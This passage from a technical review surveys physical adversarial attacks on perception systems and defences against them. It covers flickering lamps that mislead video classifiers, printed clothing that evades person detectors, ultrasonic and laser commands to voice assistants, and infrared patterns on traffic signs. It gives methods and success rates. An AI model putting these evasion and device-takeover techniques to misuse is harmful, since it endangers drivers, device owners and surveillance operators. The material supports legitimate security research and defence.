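The universal patterns change each value by about 40 to 46 on the same scale. Li and colleagues' universal perturbation for video streams stayed within 10, but it could change each pixel by a different amount. An attacker who can set only three numbers per frame has much less freedom and needs a stronger change. A pattern for a single action requires a change of intermediate strength. Naeh and colleagues trained one on videos of the triple jump, and it made I3D mislabel 85.1 percent of new triple-jump videos at a thickness of 9.6 percent.

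Like Li and colleagues' circular perturbation, a pattern played by a lamp has to work wherever the clip begins. To make the pattern time-invariant, the researchers shifted it relative to the video by a random number of frames during training. For single videos, this kept the success rate at 100 percent but raised thickness from 1.0 to 3.3 percent and roughness from 0.83 to 3.3 percent. One pattern trained this way settled into a cycle of eight frames. A short cycle gives the classifier much the same input wherever it starts, but at 25 frames per second this one repeats about three times a second, which is slow enough for people to notice when the change is strong.

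Changes this strong might confuse a classifier even if they were random. Pony and colleagues tested this with several kinds of random flicker. With offsets limited to 20 percent of the pixel range, the best random pattern made I3D mislabel 48 percent of videos, compared with 93 percent for the optimised pattern. Optimisation therefore nearly doubled the success rate, but an attacker who knew nothing about the model could have achieved about half of that rate with random flicker.

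They repeated the comparison on three other convolutional networks. At each size they tried, a universal pattern built for the network being attacked did best, followed by patterns built for one of the other networks, with random flicker last. They did not test transfer to or from I3D because it takes its input in a different form. *NetFlick* (2023) later applied flickering perturbations to neural networks that compress video.

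### A coloured bulb in a room

For the physical demonstration, described in *Supplementary Material for the Paper*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor put a colour-changing LED bulb in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera. The camera filmed 25 frames per second. A computer sent colours to the bulb over Wi-Fi and ran I3D twice a second on the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video. In their illustration, I3D correctly labels a person juggling balls under normal light, but labels the action "skydiving" when the bulb plays the pattern.

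The bulb reproduces the digital pattern only approximately. It takes a short time to reach a new colour (its rise time), so it cannot follow abrupt jumps between frames. The team had to calibrate the bulb and account for this delay. The bulb can reproduce smooth patterns more accurately, so the penalty on roughness helps the physical attack and also makes the pattern less noticeable. The digital perturbation adds the same amount to every pixel, but the bulb's light changes a white wall more than a dark jacket because the wall reflects more of it.

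Pony and colleagues demonstrated a scene-specific attack and a universal one. For the scene-specific attack, they filmed someone ironing under normal light, computed a time-invariant perturbation for that recording, and then played the perturbation through the bulb in a similar scene. They say the attack was still very effective with a small perturbation, although the person stood in a different position and wore different clothes. The scene-specific attack requires the attacker to know the place and the action in advance and to have filmed them. The universal attack does not, but the researchers admit that people can see it.

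The evidence for both versions consists of demonstration videos. The supplement gives no success rate for the room attacks and reports no test with viewers, so it is unclear how often the attacks work or how noticeable the light is to someone in the room. The 2020 version describes the perturbation as "practically unnoticed by human observers", while the abstract of the published paper says only that it "in some cases may be unnoticeable".

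Naeh and colleagues also suggest why a visible flicker might not matter. Some systems have no human observer, and an observer who sees the flicker may not realise that someone is attacking the classifier, since failing lamps and cheap cameras flicker too.

### Patterns printed on clothing

Other attackers want a system to overlook a person. A person detector draws a box around each person it finds in a frame and gives the box a confidence score. Software that counts or follows people usually acts only on boxes that score above a threshold, so the attacker has to push the score below it. In 2019, Thys and colleagues did this with a printed patch on cardboard that a person held in front of their body. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the patch mostly stopped working once they printed it on a shirt, because the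 fabric stretches and wrinkles as the wearer moves.

They measured this movement by filming people in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. The corners of the squares served as control points, and their positions in two frames showed how the fabric had moved in between. A thin plate spline, a standard formula for bending one image to fit another, filled in the movement of every other point:

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\varphi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\|\hat p_i - p\|_2), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

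Here p is a point on the shirt with coordinates φ and ψ, $\hat p_i$ are the n control points, and Δ is how far p moves in one direction. The first three terms shift and stretch the whole pattern, and the sum bends it locally. Xu and colleagues fitted a and c separately for horizontal and vertical movement, so that the control points moved as they did in the video.

They then optimised one pattern over about 2,000 video frames using expectation over transformation, and included these bends among the random distortions. They also measured how 960 colours changed when printed on fabric. The attack minimised the highest "person" score in each frame. It did not limit how far the shirt's colours could depart from those of an ordinary shirt, but it penalised differences between neighbouring pixels.

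| Pattern printed on a T-shirt | Success in filmed tests, YOLOv2 | Success in filmed tests, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Design of Thys and colleagues | 18% | 14% |
| Optimised without the cloth model | 37% | 26% |
| Optimised with the cloth model | 57% | 47% |

The cloth model accounts for about 20 percentage points of the success rate. When Xu and colleagues inserted the pattern digitally instead of printing it, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time against the YOLOv2 detector and 61 percent against the Faster R-CNN detector.

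The shirt worked best on a person facing the camera. It was effective up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side, but much less so at 30 degrees, where the body hid part of the pattern. The camera could not resolve the pattern clearly beyond 7 metres. Success fell to 32 percent when the wearer sat down. In digital tests, a pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other at most 13 percent of the time, so an attacker using such a pattern would need to know which detector the system used. A pattern trained on both at once succeeded 53 percent of the time on YOLOv2 and 47 percent on Faster R-CNN.

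### Staying hidden for a whole clip

Xu and colleagues counted success by frame. At 57 percent, the detector still finds the wearer in 43 percent of frames, and a single one may be enough to raise an alarm. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore designed a shirt, trousers and a hat to hide a person throughout a walk. They simulated the moving body and fabric, and weighted the frames of each simulated video by

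$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\gamma L(x_t))}{\sum_{k}\exp(\gamma L(x_k))}$$

where $L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence that frame t contains the person and γ is 2. For two frames with confidences of 0.1 and 0.9, the weights are 0.17 and 0.83. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the moments when the detector is most likely to find the wearer, instead of making a well-hidden frame even better hidden.

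Zhou and colleagues had the clothes made and filmed them indoors and outdoors from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres. They counted a frame as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box was in the wrong place. They also measured the share of clips in which the detector missed the person in every frame.

| Version of the clothes, filmed tests | Frames hidden | Clips hidden throughout |
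|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without the weighting over time | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the simulation of moving fabric | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The weighting over time raised the share of hidden frames by about 15 percentage points and the number of clips with complete concealment from two to 19. The second effect matters more to someone who needs to cross a camera's view unseen. However, the test used only 48 clips per version, each about three seconds long, and a person who stayed in view for a minute would have many more chances of being detected.

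The two teams' per-frame rates are not directly comparable because Xu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.7, so a person whom the detector scored at 0.6 counted as hidden. Under Zhou and colleagues' threshold, the same frame would count as a failed attack unless the box was misplaced. Zhou and colleagues also report better transfer to other detectors. They optimised the clothes against YOLOv3, from 2018, and the printed versions still hid the wearer from the newer YOLOv8 in 84 percent of frames and from Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, in 63 percent.

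Infrared cameras record heat instead of colour, so fooling them takes a different pattern. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes for systems that combine visible-light and infrared cameras. In the study, volunteers walked in groups of two to four, some in the adversarial clothes and others in ordinary clothes or clothes with a random pattern. The random pattern is a control, like the random flicker in the attack on I3D, and separates the effect of the optimisation from that of wearing something unusual.

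### Looking ordinary instead of unseen

All these clothes are in plain view, so they cannot be imperceptible in the sense used for audio and video files. They can still be plausible, meaning that people may notice them but not find them suspicious, because they know an ordinary explanation. Flicker can be plausible if it looks like a faulty lamp, and a printed shirt if it looks like something a person might buy.

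Whether a shirt looks plausible depends on the setting, because people judge it by what others usually wear there. A camouflage jacket that few people would notice at an outdoor market would stand out in a bank. The norm of a perturbation cannot measure plausibility, since replacing a white shirt with an ordinary red one changes the pixels a lot but arouses no suspicion.

The imperceptibility requirement is also less necessary here than it is for photographs. The wearer of a printed shirt is still a person, so the correct answer stays the same however loud the pattern is. Some researchers use the size of the printed area as a budget for comparing attacks. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, gave their digital patterns the same area as earlier ones, at most 30 percent of the body. This limits how much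 fabric the attacker may use but not how strange it looks.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the patterns look plausible. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a two-stage method for making "legitimate" patches meant to fool people as well as detectors. Other designs imitate familiar clothing. According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), the AdvCaT design looks natural because it resembles ordinary camouflage. Zhou and colleagues started from photographs of Southeast Asian-style garments, whose busy patterns still look realistic after optimisation rearranges their colours, and limited each garment to six printable colours.

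Requiring a plausible design leaves the optimisation fewer patterns to choose from, which may weaken the attack. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated videos, AdvCaT hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 41 percent of frames, while AdvTexture, an earlier repeating pattern that does not imitate camouflage, did so in 81 percent. But the videos showed people from cameras 40 to 70 degrees above them, and AdvCaT's reported successes were at close to eye level, so the camera angle may explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' own clothes hid the wearer in 95 percent of frames in the same test. If these clothes look as natural as the team claims, a design can be plausible without weakening the attack much, but the team reports no test of how they look to other people.

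*AdvTiles* (2026) also says that it is difficult to make an attack both natural-looking and strong. Earlier methods optimised a camouflage texture as a whole, while *AdvTiles* builds one from small tiles, so that the attacker can adjust both the pattern within each tile and the arrangement. It reports an average success rate of 86.2 percent across several detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) accepts a less natural result. It attacks detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures, and uses only black and white. The paper acknowledges that real clothes have more colours and more complex textures.

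Long and colleagues instead hid a conspicuous pattern until the wearer needed it, covering it with a dye that is black when cool and turns transparent at about 30 °C. The garment looks like a plain black T-shirt when the heating pads under its fabric are off. When switched on, the battery-powered pads reveal the pattern within 50 seconds, and their shapes form a second pattern visible to infrared cameras.

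Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80 percent in physical tests in places such as a street, a lift and a shopping mall. In digital tests, the pattern hid between 38 and 54 percent of the people whom four detectors otherwise found in a set of ordinary photographs, and between 80 and 89 percent in one set of infrared images. The physical success rate may be higher partly because the team printed only the ten patterns that did best digitally. The shirt is plausible only while it is inactive, so it helps someone walk past a guard before reaching the camera. Once active, the pattern is as conspicuous as any other, and a bystander might see it appear. It would presumably also show without heating on a day warmer than 30 °C.

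### Who is watching the camera feed

Whether the attacker needs a plausible pattern depends on who sees it. Long and colleagues point out that surveillance video goes either to software that makes decisions automatically or to people who help analyze it. In a fully automatic system, such as one that counts visitors, nobody watches the video, so the attacker only has to worry about people at the scene.

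Many systems could also fall between the two, with software that searches the video and alerts a person when it finds something. In such a system, an attack on a person detector has an advantage over one on an action classifier. If the detector misses the intruder, the operator gets no alert and has no reason to look at that camera, however odd the intruder's clothes are. The flickering bulb makes I3D produce a wrong label, and an operator who sees "skydiving" next to a picture of someone in a living room may suspect a problem.

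A guard who watches the feed continuously will see the wearer even if the pattern is plausible or imperceptible. Against such a guard, plausibility helps only if the wearer has another reason to be there, as a customer would who wants to avoid automatic tracking but does not mind the staff seeing them. Long and colleagues have a similar use in mind, since they present their shirt as a way to protect privacy. Plausibility also matters if someone reviews the recording later and tries to work out why the system missed a person.

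As with Gilmer and colleagues' stop sign, the attacker may have a simpler option. On a rainy day, someone who wants to escape a person detector could carry a large umbrella, which may hide most of their body from an overhead camera. The studies of clothing compare their designs with other adversarial patterns, random patterns and normal clothes. An umbrella would be a harder baseline to beat, because it requires no knowledge of the detector and would not make a guard suspicious.

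## Signals that microphones and cameras record and people do not perceive

The attacks described so far hide a perturbation by keeping it small, masking it with louder sound or making it look ordinary. An attacker can also use a signal that the sensor records but people cannot perceive. Microphones respond to ultrasound, sound above about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz). Many cameras respond to infrared light and to flicker too fast for the eye to see.

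A signal that people do not perceive can still be very strong. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent commands to voice assistants with ultrasound that measured 125 dB ten centimetres from the loudspeaker. This would be painfully loud at a pitch that people can hear. The attack is hard to notice because of its pitch, so a limit on the size of the signal would not describe its imperceptibility. The physics of the sensor and the equipment constrain the attacker.

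### How a microphone turns ultrasound into a command

A voice assistant should ignore ultrasound, because a filter removes frequencies above the audible range before the device digitises the sound. But the microphone and its amplifier come before this filter, and their output is not exactly proportional to their input. Zhang and colleagues model the output as

$$s_{out}(t) = A\,s_{in}(t) + B\,s_{in}^2(t)$$

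where A and B are constants that depend on the hardware. The attacker takes a recording of a spoken command, m(t), and varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with it. Engineers call this amplitude modulation, and the tone is the carrier. With a carrier of frequency $f_c$, the microphone receives

$$s_{in}(t) = \left(1+m(t)\right)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

All of this signal lies close to $f_c$, so the filter removes the term $A\,s_{in}$. The squared term behaves differently. Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\theta)$,

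$$B\,s_{in}^2(t) = \frac{B}{2}\left(1+2m(t)+m^2(t)\right) + \frac{B}{2}\left(1+m(t)\right)^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The last part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes it too. The rest consists of a constant, a copy of the command ($B\,m(t)$), and some distortion from $m^2(t)$. The copy has ordinary speech frequencies, so it passes the filter and reaches the recogniser as if someone had spoken it.

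A 2 kHz tone modulated onto a 25 kHz carrier produces ultrasound at 23, 25 and 27 kHz. The microphone's output also contains a 2 kHz tone, which is the difference between neighbouring frequencies, and a 4 kHz tone a quarter as strong. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) gives the same expression for the low-frequency output of its attack, so the principle has not changed since 2017.

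A voice covers a range of frequencies, so it spreads the signal to both sides of the carrier. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which describes the same method, allows for 8 kHz on each side and concludes that the carrier must be at 28 kHz or higher. But the car that Zhang and colleagues tested responded only to carriers between 21 and 23 kHz, which probably left part of the command below 20 kHz. When they used a phone to play a command on a 20 or 21 kHz carrier, they heard a sound like crickets.

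*MetaGuardian* (2025) says inaudible attacks typically use frequencies between 16 and 40 kHz. This range includes near-ultrasound, just below 20 kHz, which hides a command from many adults but not from children. Zhang and colleagues avoided 18 to 20 kHz for this reason.

### Range through air and through a table

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They counted a command as successful only if the transcript matched it completely. The maximum attack distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, with 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo and 10 centimetres for a car. An iPhone 6 Plus responded to its wake word but recognised none of the commands. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30 percent of the time with street noise.

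The need to stay inaudible limits the power of the ultrasound, and therefore its range. The attacker's loudspeaker is not perfectly linear either, so at high power it produces an audible copy of the command. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how another team reduced this leakage by dividing the command among 61 loudspeakers. Leakage still limited the range to 7.62 metres.

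Obstacles block ultrasound in air, so some attackers send it through the table the phone is lying on. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compensates for this distortion and imitates the owner's voice. Across six phones, its median success rate was above 89.8 percent for waking the assistant and above 82.8 percent for complete commands. An earlier attack through tables woke the assistant at most 74 percent of the time. Half the commands still worked at 113 to 158 centimetres, depending on the table's material. The attacker must hide equipment under the table beforehand. The training data included the same table materials as the tests, so the attack might work less well on an unfamiliar table.

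### Commands carried by laser light

Sugawara and colleagues used a laser instead of sound. They varied its brightness in step with a spoken command and aimed it at a microphone, which produced the same kind of electrical signal as it would for speech. They found that light creates a current in the microphone's chip and also appears to make the membrane vibrate.

"Light Commands" tested laser attacks on 17 voice-controlled devices and required each device to recognise four commands three times in a row. At a distance of 30 centimetres, the laser power needed ranged from 0.5 to 60 milliwatts. With 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, the attack controlled two smart speakers from 110 metres away, the longest distance that could be tested safely. The phones were harder to attack, and even 60 milliwatts worked only up to 5 or 10 metres. The laser needs a clear line of sight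 to the microphone, though it also works through a closed window.

The laser is silent, but Sugawara and colleagues made these measurements with blue light, which someone near the device could see. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this by using an infrared laser. One of their test commands set the volume to zero so that the voice assistant's spoken reply would not attract attention.

### Correct transcripts of unauthorised commands

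In both the ultrasonic and the laser attack, the attacker sends an ordinary spoken command and the recogniser transcribes it correctly, so neither attack needs an adversarial example. Both attacks exploit the assumption that the owner will hear any command the device receives. Adversarial training would not help against this, and a recogniser that copes better with distorted speech might be easier to attack.

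The imperceptibility constraint requires only that these attacks go unnoticed, because, as with Carlini and colleagues' distorted commands, there is no original recording to preserve. Researchers compare such attacks by distance and power instead of by a norm. *MetaGuardian* accordingly lists adversarial, inaudible and laser attacks as separate types.

Attacks on image classifiers are different, because an invisible signal must still make the model give a wrong label.

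### Stripes from a lamp that looks steady

Pony and colleagues attacked a video classifier with a bulb that changed colour slowly enough for people to see. A lamp that flickers much faster looks steady, because the eye averages its light over time. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another, so each row captures the lamp at a slightly different moment. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (*Invisible Perturbations*, 2020) used this to add coloured stripes to photographs of an object lit by such a lamp.

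If b(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, row r receives the average brightness

$$\bar b_r = \frac{1}{E}\int_{0}^{E} b(s_r+u)\,du$$

where $s_r$ is the moment at which the row's exposure begins and E is the exposure time. The image is the scene under the room's own light plus the scene under the attacker's lamp, with each row of the second part multiplied by its $\bar b_r$.

The phone camera in the experiments started a new row about every 10 microseconds. If the lamp is on for one millisecond and off for the next, about 100 bright rows alternate with 100 dark ones. An exposure of 1/2000 of a second keeps these stripes but blurs their edges. At 1/500 of a second, every row averages one full cycle of the lamp, so the stripes disappear.

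Sayles and colleagues optimised the lamp's colours with full knowledge of the image classifier, ResNet-101. They used expectation over transformation to account for different viewpoints and for not knowing when the camera would take the picture. They did not limit the $\ell_p$ norm, because they considered the light invisible by design. The hardware was more restrictive, because the lamp can add only translucent stripes. This ruled out many target labels, so they chose labels that the classifier already tended towards under this kind of light. In simulation, success rates for 15 combinations of object and target ranged from 35 to 99 percent.

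In physical tests from various angles and distances, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84 percent of images at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second and in 72 percent at 1/750. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, and bright surroundings also weakened it.

The claim that the flicker is invisible depends on its speed. Individual colours last a fraction of a millisecond, but the whole pattern repeats about 33 times a second, according to the reported figures for this phone. People can see strong flicker at that rate, so the lamp will look steady only if its brightness, averaged over longer parts of the pattern, varies little. A test with viewers would be the best way to check this.

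### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Camera sensors commonly detect near-infrared light with wavelengths up to about 1,000 nanometres, while human vision ends at about 760. A filter can block this light, but car makers often omit it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) reports that the filter adds cost and makes it harder for cameras to see in the dark and detect lane markings.

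Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared light onto traffic signs through a film with small opaque squares. The camera recorded a colour shift everywhere except in the squares' shadows. The researchers optimised the squares' positions using only the classifier's scores. In simulated tests under near darkness, the optimised patterns changed the label of 90.6 percent of German signs on average, about twice the rate for randomly placed squares.

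Unlike earlier infrared attacks on traffic signs, the attack by Zimmer and colleagues let them choose the wrong label. This matters because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive on. In simulation, they produced the chosen label for up to 76 percent of German stop signs and 98 percent of American ones. They report success rates of up to 100 percent in physical tests, including one with a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. A lamp of fixed power has less effect in brighter daylight.

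Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, instead put a spinning blade with infrared lights in front of the sign. During a long enough exposure, the moving lights draw a complete disc or part of one. The attackers used simulation to decide where to place the display, and then filmed real signs with a camera that had no infrared filter. They tested 12 models in total. The table gives the share of misclassified frames for two of them, with a full disc 30 centimetres wide:

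| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h limit, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h limit, ConvNeXt small | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off and the blade still spinning, both models classified every frame correctly, so the blade alone did not cause the errors. The most common wrong label was "no vehicles", a German sign with an empty white disc inside a red ring. A bright disc covering the middle of another sign may look similar.

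A car approaching the speed limit sign would often recognise it by the time it was 5 metres away, but Kühr and colleagues point out that this leaves little time to react. The attack succeeded more often at that distance in night tests with car headlights. It does not work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure is too short to capture a full rotation. A pedestrian could also notice the motor and spinning blade attached to the sign, even if the light itself is invisible.

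Infrared light can also mislead face recognition. But according to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), attacks built for ordinary cameras transfer poorly to systems that recognise faces in near-infrared, partly because those systems filter the light they receive.

### Countermeasures in the sensor and the signal

The most direct defence against ultrasonic commands is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues attribute the iPhone 6 Plus's resistance to its microphone. A filter must remove the ultrasound before the microphone or amplifier creates a low-frequency copy of the command, because that copy has the same frequencies as real speech. *MetaGuardian* notes that modifying commercial microphones and adding external filters are difficult in practice. Devices already in use would also keep their old microphones.

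Software can look for traces that demodulation leaves in the recording. Zhang and colleagues found that recordings of attacks differ from those of genuine speech between 500 and 1,000 hertz, and trained a classifier to detect the difference. It classified all 14 test samples correctly, seven of them attacks. This is weak evidence, because the samples were all synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", and a detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time.

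Another detector, EarArray, relies on the fact that ultrasound fades faster in air than audible sound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray recognised inaudible commands with 99 percent accuracy. Liu and colleagues object that an assistant may carry out a command before a detector flags it, and that switching off the microphone also stops the owner from giving commands.

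Their own defence is a universal adversarial perturbation that the phone plays continuously as a quiet high-frequency sound. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone mixes the two signals, and the perturbation makes the recogniser misread the command. Without an attack, almost none of the perturbation reaches the speech frequencies. The defence blocked more than 98 percent of commands from three attacks at 50 centimetres and did not stop normal speech from waking the assistant. However, the sound's carrier is at 18 kHz, which some children can hear. None of the three attacks was designed to overcome this defence either.

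Laser attacks require different defences. Sugawara and colleagues covered a microphone's chip with opaque material, which removed the signal the laser produced in the chip but not the one it produced in the membrane. Fabric over the microphone opening did not stop the attack. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes detecting laser commands from artefacts in the microphone's signal.

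An infrared filter would block the light used in both traffic sign attacks but worsen the camera's vision at night. Zimmer and colleagues instead propose software that detects infrared patterns on signs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was up to 99 percent. Kühr and colleagues also built a version of their display that uses visible light, which an infrared filter would not block but people could see.

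Changing the exposure time weakens one of the two flickering attacks but strengthens the other. A longer exposure blurs the stripes from a fast lamp, but also gives a spinning display time to complete its pattern. A shorter exposure captures only fragments of the display's pattern, but makes the lamp's stripes sharper. The scene also limits the choice of exposure, because long exposures blur moving objects and short ones make dark scenes noisy. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would prevent the stripes, but Sayles and colleagues note that rolling shutters are cheaper and allow higher frame rates.

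## Defences for speech recognisers and video classifiers

A filter in the sensor can block ultrasound or infrared light, but it cannot remove perturbations made of ordinary sound or pixel values. To stop these, a defender has to change the model or process the input before the model receives it.

Many such defences work well until someone designs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, usually by including it in the optimisation. If a processing step has no usable gradient, such as rounding, the attacker applies it but calculates the gradient as if the step had left the input unchanged. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can use expectation over transformation, as when the room where the audio will play is unknown.

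### Removing sound that people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) designed *Dompteur* to force attackers to make audible changes, rather than to prevent every adversarial example. An attack that people can hear is much less useful. Attackers can otherwise hide their changes because a recogniser uses parts of a recording that people cannot hear.

Dompteur is a version of the hybrid recogniser Kaldi that discards those parts. It computes the hearing threshold H(n, k) for each window n and frequency k, using the same kind of model as the attacks that hide noise under speech. It then multiplies the recording's spectrum S by a mask:

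$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin Φ, in decibels, controls how much the filter removes. If the threshold is 40 dB and Φ is 0, the filter removes a component of 38 dB and keeps one of 45 dB. If Φ is 12, it removes both, although people could hear the second. Another filter removes everything below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, where speech carries little information. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered recordings so that it would learn to recognise speech without the removed sound.

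On clean speech, ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for Dompteur with Φ set to 0 and 7.83 percent with Φ set to 14. Ordinary Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.74 percent on filtered recordings, which supports the researchers' view that it had relied on sound people cannot hear.

They then attacked Dompteur with full knowledge of both filters and no limit on perturbation size. The target transcription was always "send secret financial report", and they kept the least noisy successful version of each of 50 clips. They measured noise with the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratio over segments of 16 milliseconds. A negative value means the perturbation is generally stronger than the speech.

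| System and attack | Successful attacks, out of 50 | Average segmental ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no hearing thresholds | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, noise hidden with hearing thresholds | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure compares hidden attacks on Kaldi with attacks on Dompteur at a margin of 12, only two of which succeeded. The drop in successful attacks is stronger evidence for the defence than an average over two clips.

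Removing only inaudible sound gave much less protection. With Φ at 0, every attack succeeded, and the ratio was only about 5 dB lower than for the hidden attacks on Kaldi. One likely reason is that the filter removes quiet components but not quiet changes to loud ones. If the speech has a component of 60 dB and the attacker adds 40 dB at the same frequency, the level changes by less than 1 dB. The total is still far above the threshold, so the filter keeps it, and the speech may mask the change. Dompteur's strongest results therefore depend on discarding audible sound as well, which makes the recogniser less accurate.

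In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. They heard the original, a deliberately degraded version, a hidden attack on Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12. Which version they heard explained 82 percent of the variation in the speech ratings, and Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly noticeable. But that percentage also reflects ratings of the original and the degraded version, so it does not measure the difference between the two recognisers alone. The adaptive attack also apparently did not use hearing thresholds to hide its noise. It tested whether a command could get past the filters, and an attacker who also tried to make the command inconspicuous might have produced cleaner clips.

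Making an attack audible helps only if someone hears it and finds it suspicious. Most people who listened to Yuan and colleagues' songs did not find them suspicious.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Other defences rely on speech being a sequence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, transcribed both a whole recording and its first half alone. The transcript of the first half should match the beginning of the full transcript. A perturbation built to produce a particular sentence needs the whole recording, so it may fail when half is missing.

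In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a clean recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". One of those six words differs from the full transcript, so the word error rate is 17 percent. It transcribed an adversarial version as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone as "he goes cancer". None of these three words matches "hey google please", so the error rate is 100 percent. A detector with a threshold of 50 percent would accept the clean recording and flag the attack.

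Yang and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Against Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, the detector's AUC was 0.93 on audiobook readings and 0.936 on another public speech collection.

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. Perturbing only the first part of a clip almost never worked, and neither did attacking the two parts separately and joining them. Their best attempt optimised the full transcript and the transcript of the first half together. This lowered the AUC to 0.607 when the detector also used the first half, but the AUC was 0.889 when the detector chose a random length between 20 and 80 percent of the clip. They concluded that the method resisted adaptive attacks.

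*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that the failure of these attacks suggests a problem with the attacks themselves. They had no limit on the perturbation, so they should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. The paper's new attack minimises much the same loss, but requires the right output for the first quarter, half and three quarters of the clip at once, which was enough to cover the lengths in between. It produced the target sentence and fooled the randomised detector every time. Evading the detector made the perturbation barely louder. The median of the largest change rose from 41 to 46, on a scale where 16-bit samples span 65,536 values.

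An untargeted attack might evade a defence that compares the transcripts of a whole recording and its first half, even if the attack wasn't designed to do so. If a segment like the one by Raina and colleagues makes the recogniser return an empty transcript for both, the two transcripts match.

### Predicting and shuffling video frames

Video allows a similar check because neighbouring frames usually resemble each other. AdvIT, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2019, predicts a frame from its neighbours and flags the real frame if the model's outputs for the two differ. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT detects attacked videos but does not restore the correct label. It also describes a method by Jia and colleagues that rebuilds perturbed frames from clean ones next to them, though they tested it only against black-box attacks.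 This repair suits attacks that alter a few frames, like the one by Wei and colleagues, but not Li and colleagues' perturbation for video streams, which leaves no clean frames to rebuild from.

*PAT* (2021) trains a network to recognise an adversarial frame from the frames immediately before and after it. The network relies mainly on what changes between frames. Its training examples contain artificial perturbations, so the defender doesn't need to know the real attack in advance.

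Newer attacks differ in whether they preserve consistency between frames. Lu and colleagues make the features of consecutive frames less alike, which a consistency check might catch. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) uses a generative model to alter inconspicuous details while keeping the video smooth, and reports better scores for motion smoothness and flicker than the attacks it was compared with. These scores measure how the video looks, so they do not prove that the attack would evade AdvIT. They do weaken the assumption that an attacked video must be inconsistent.

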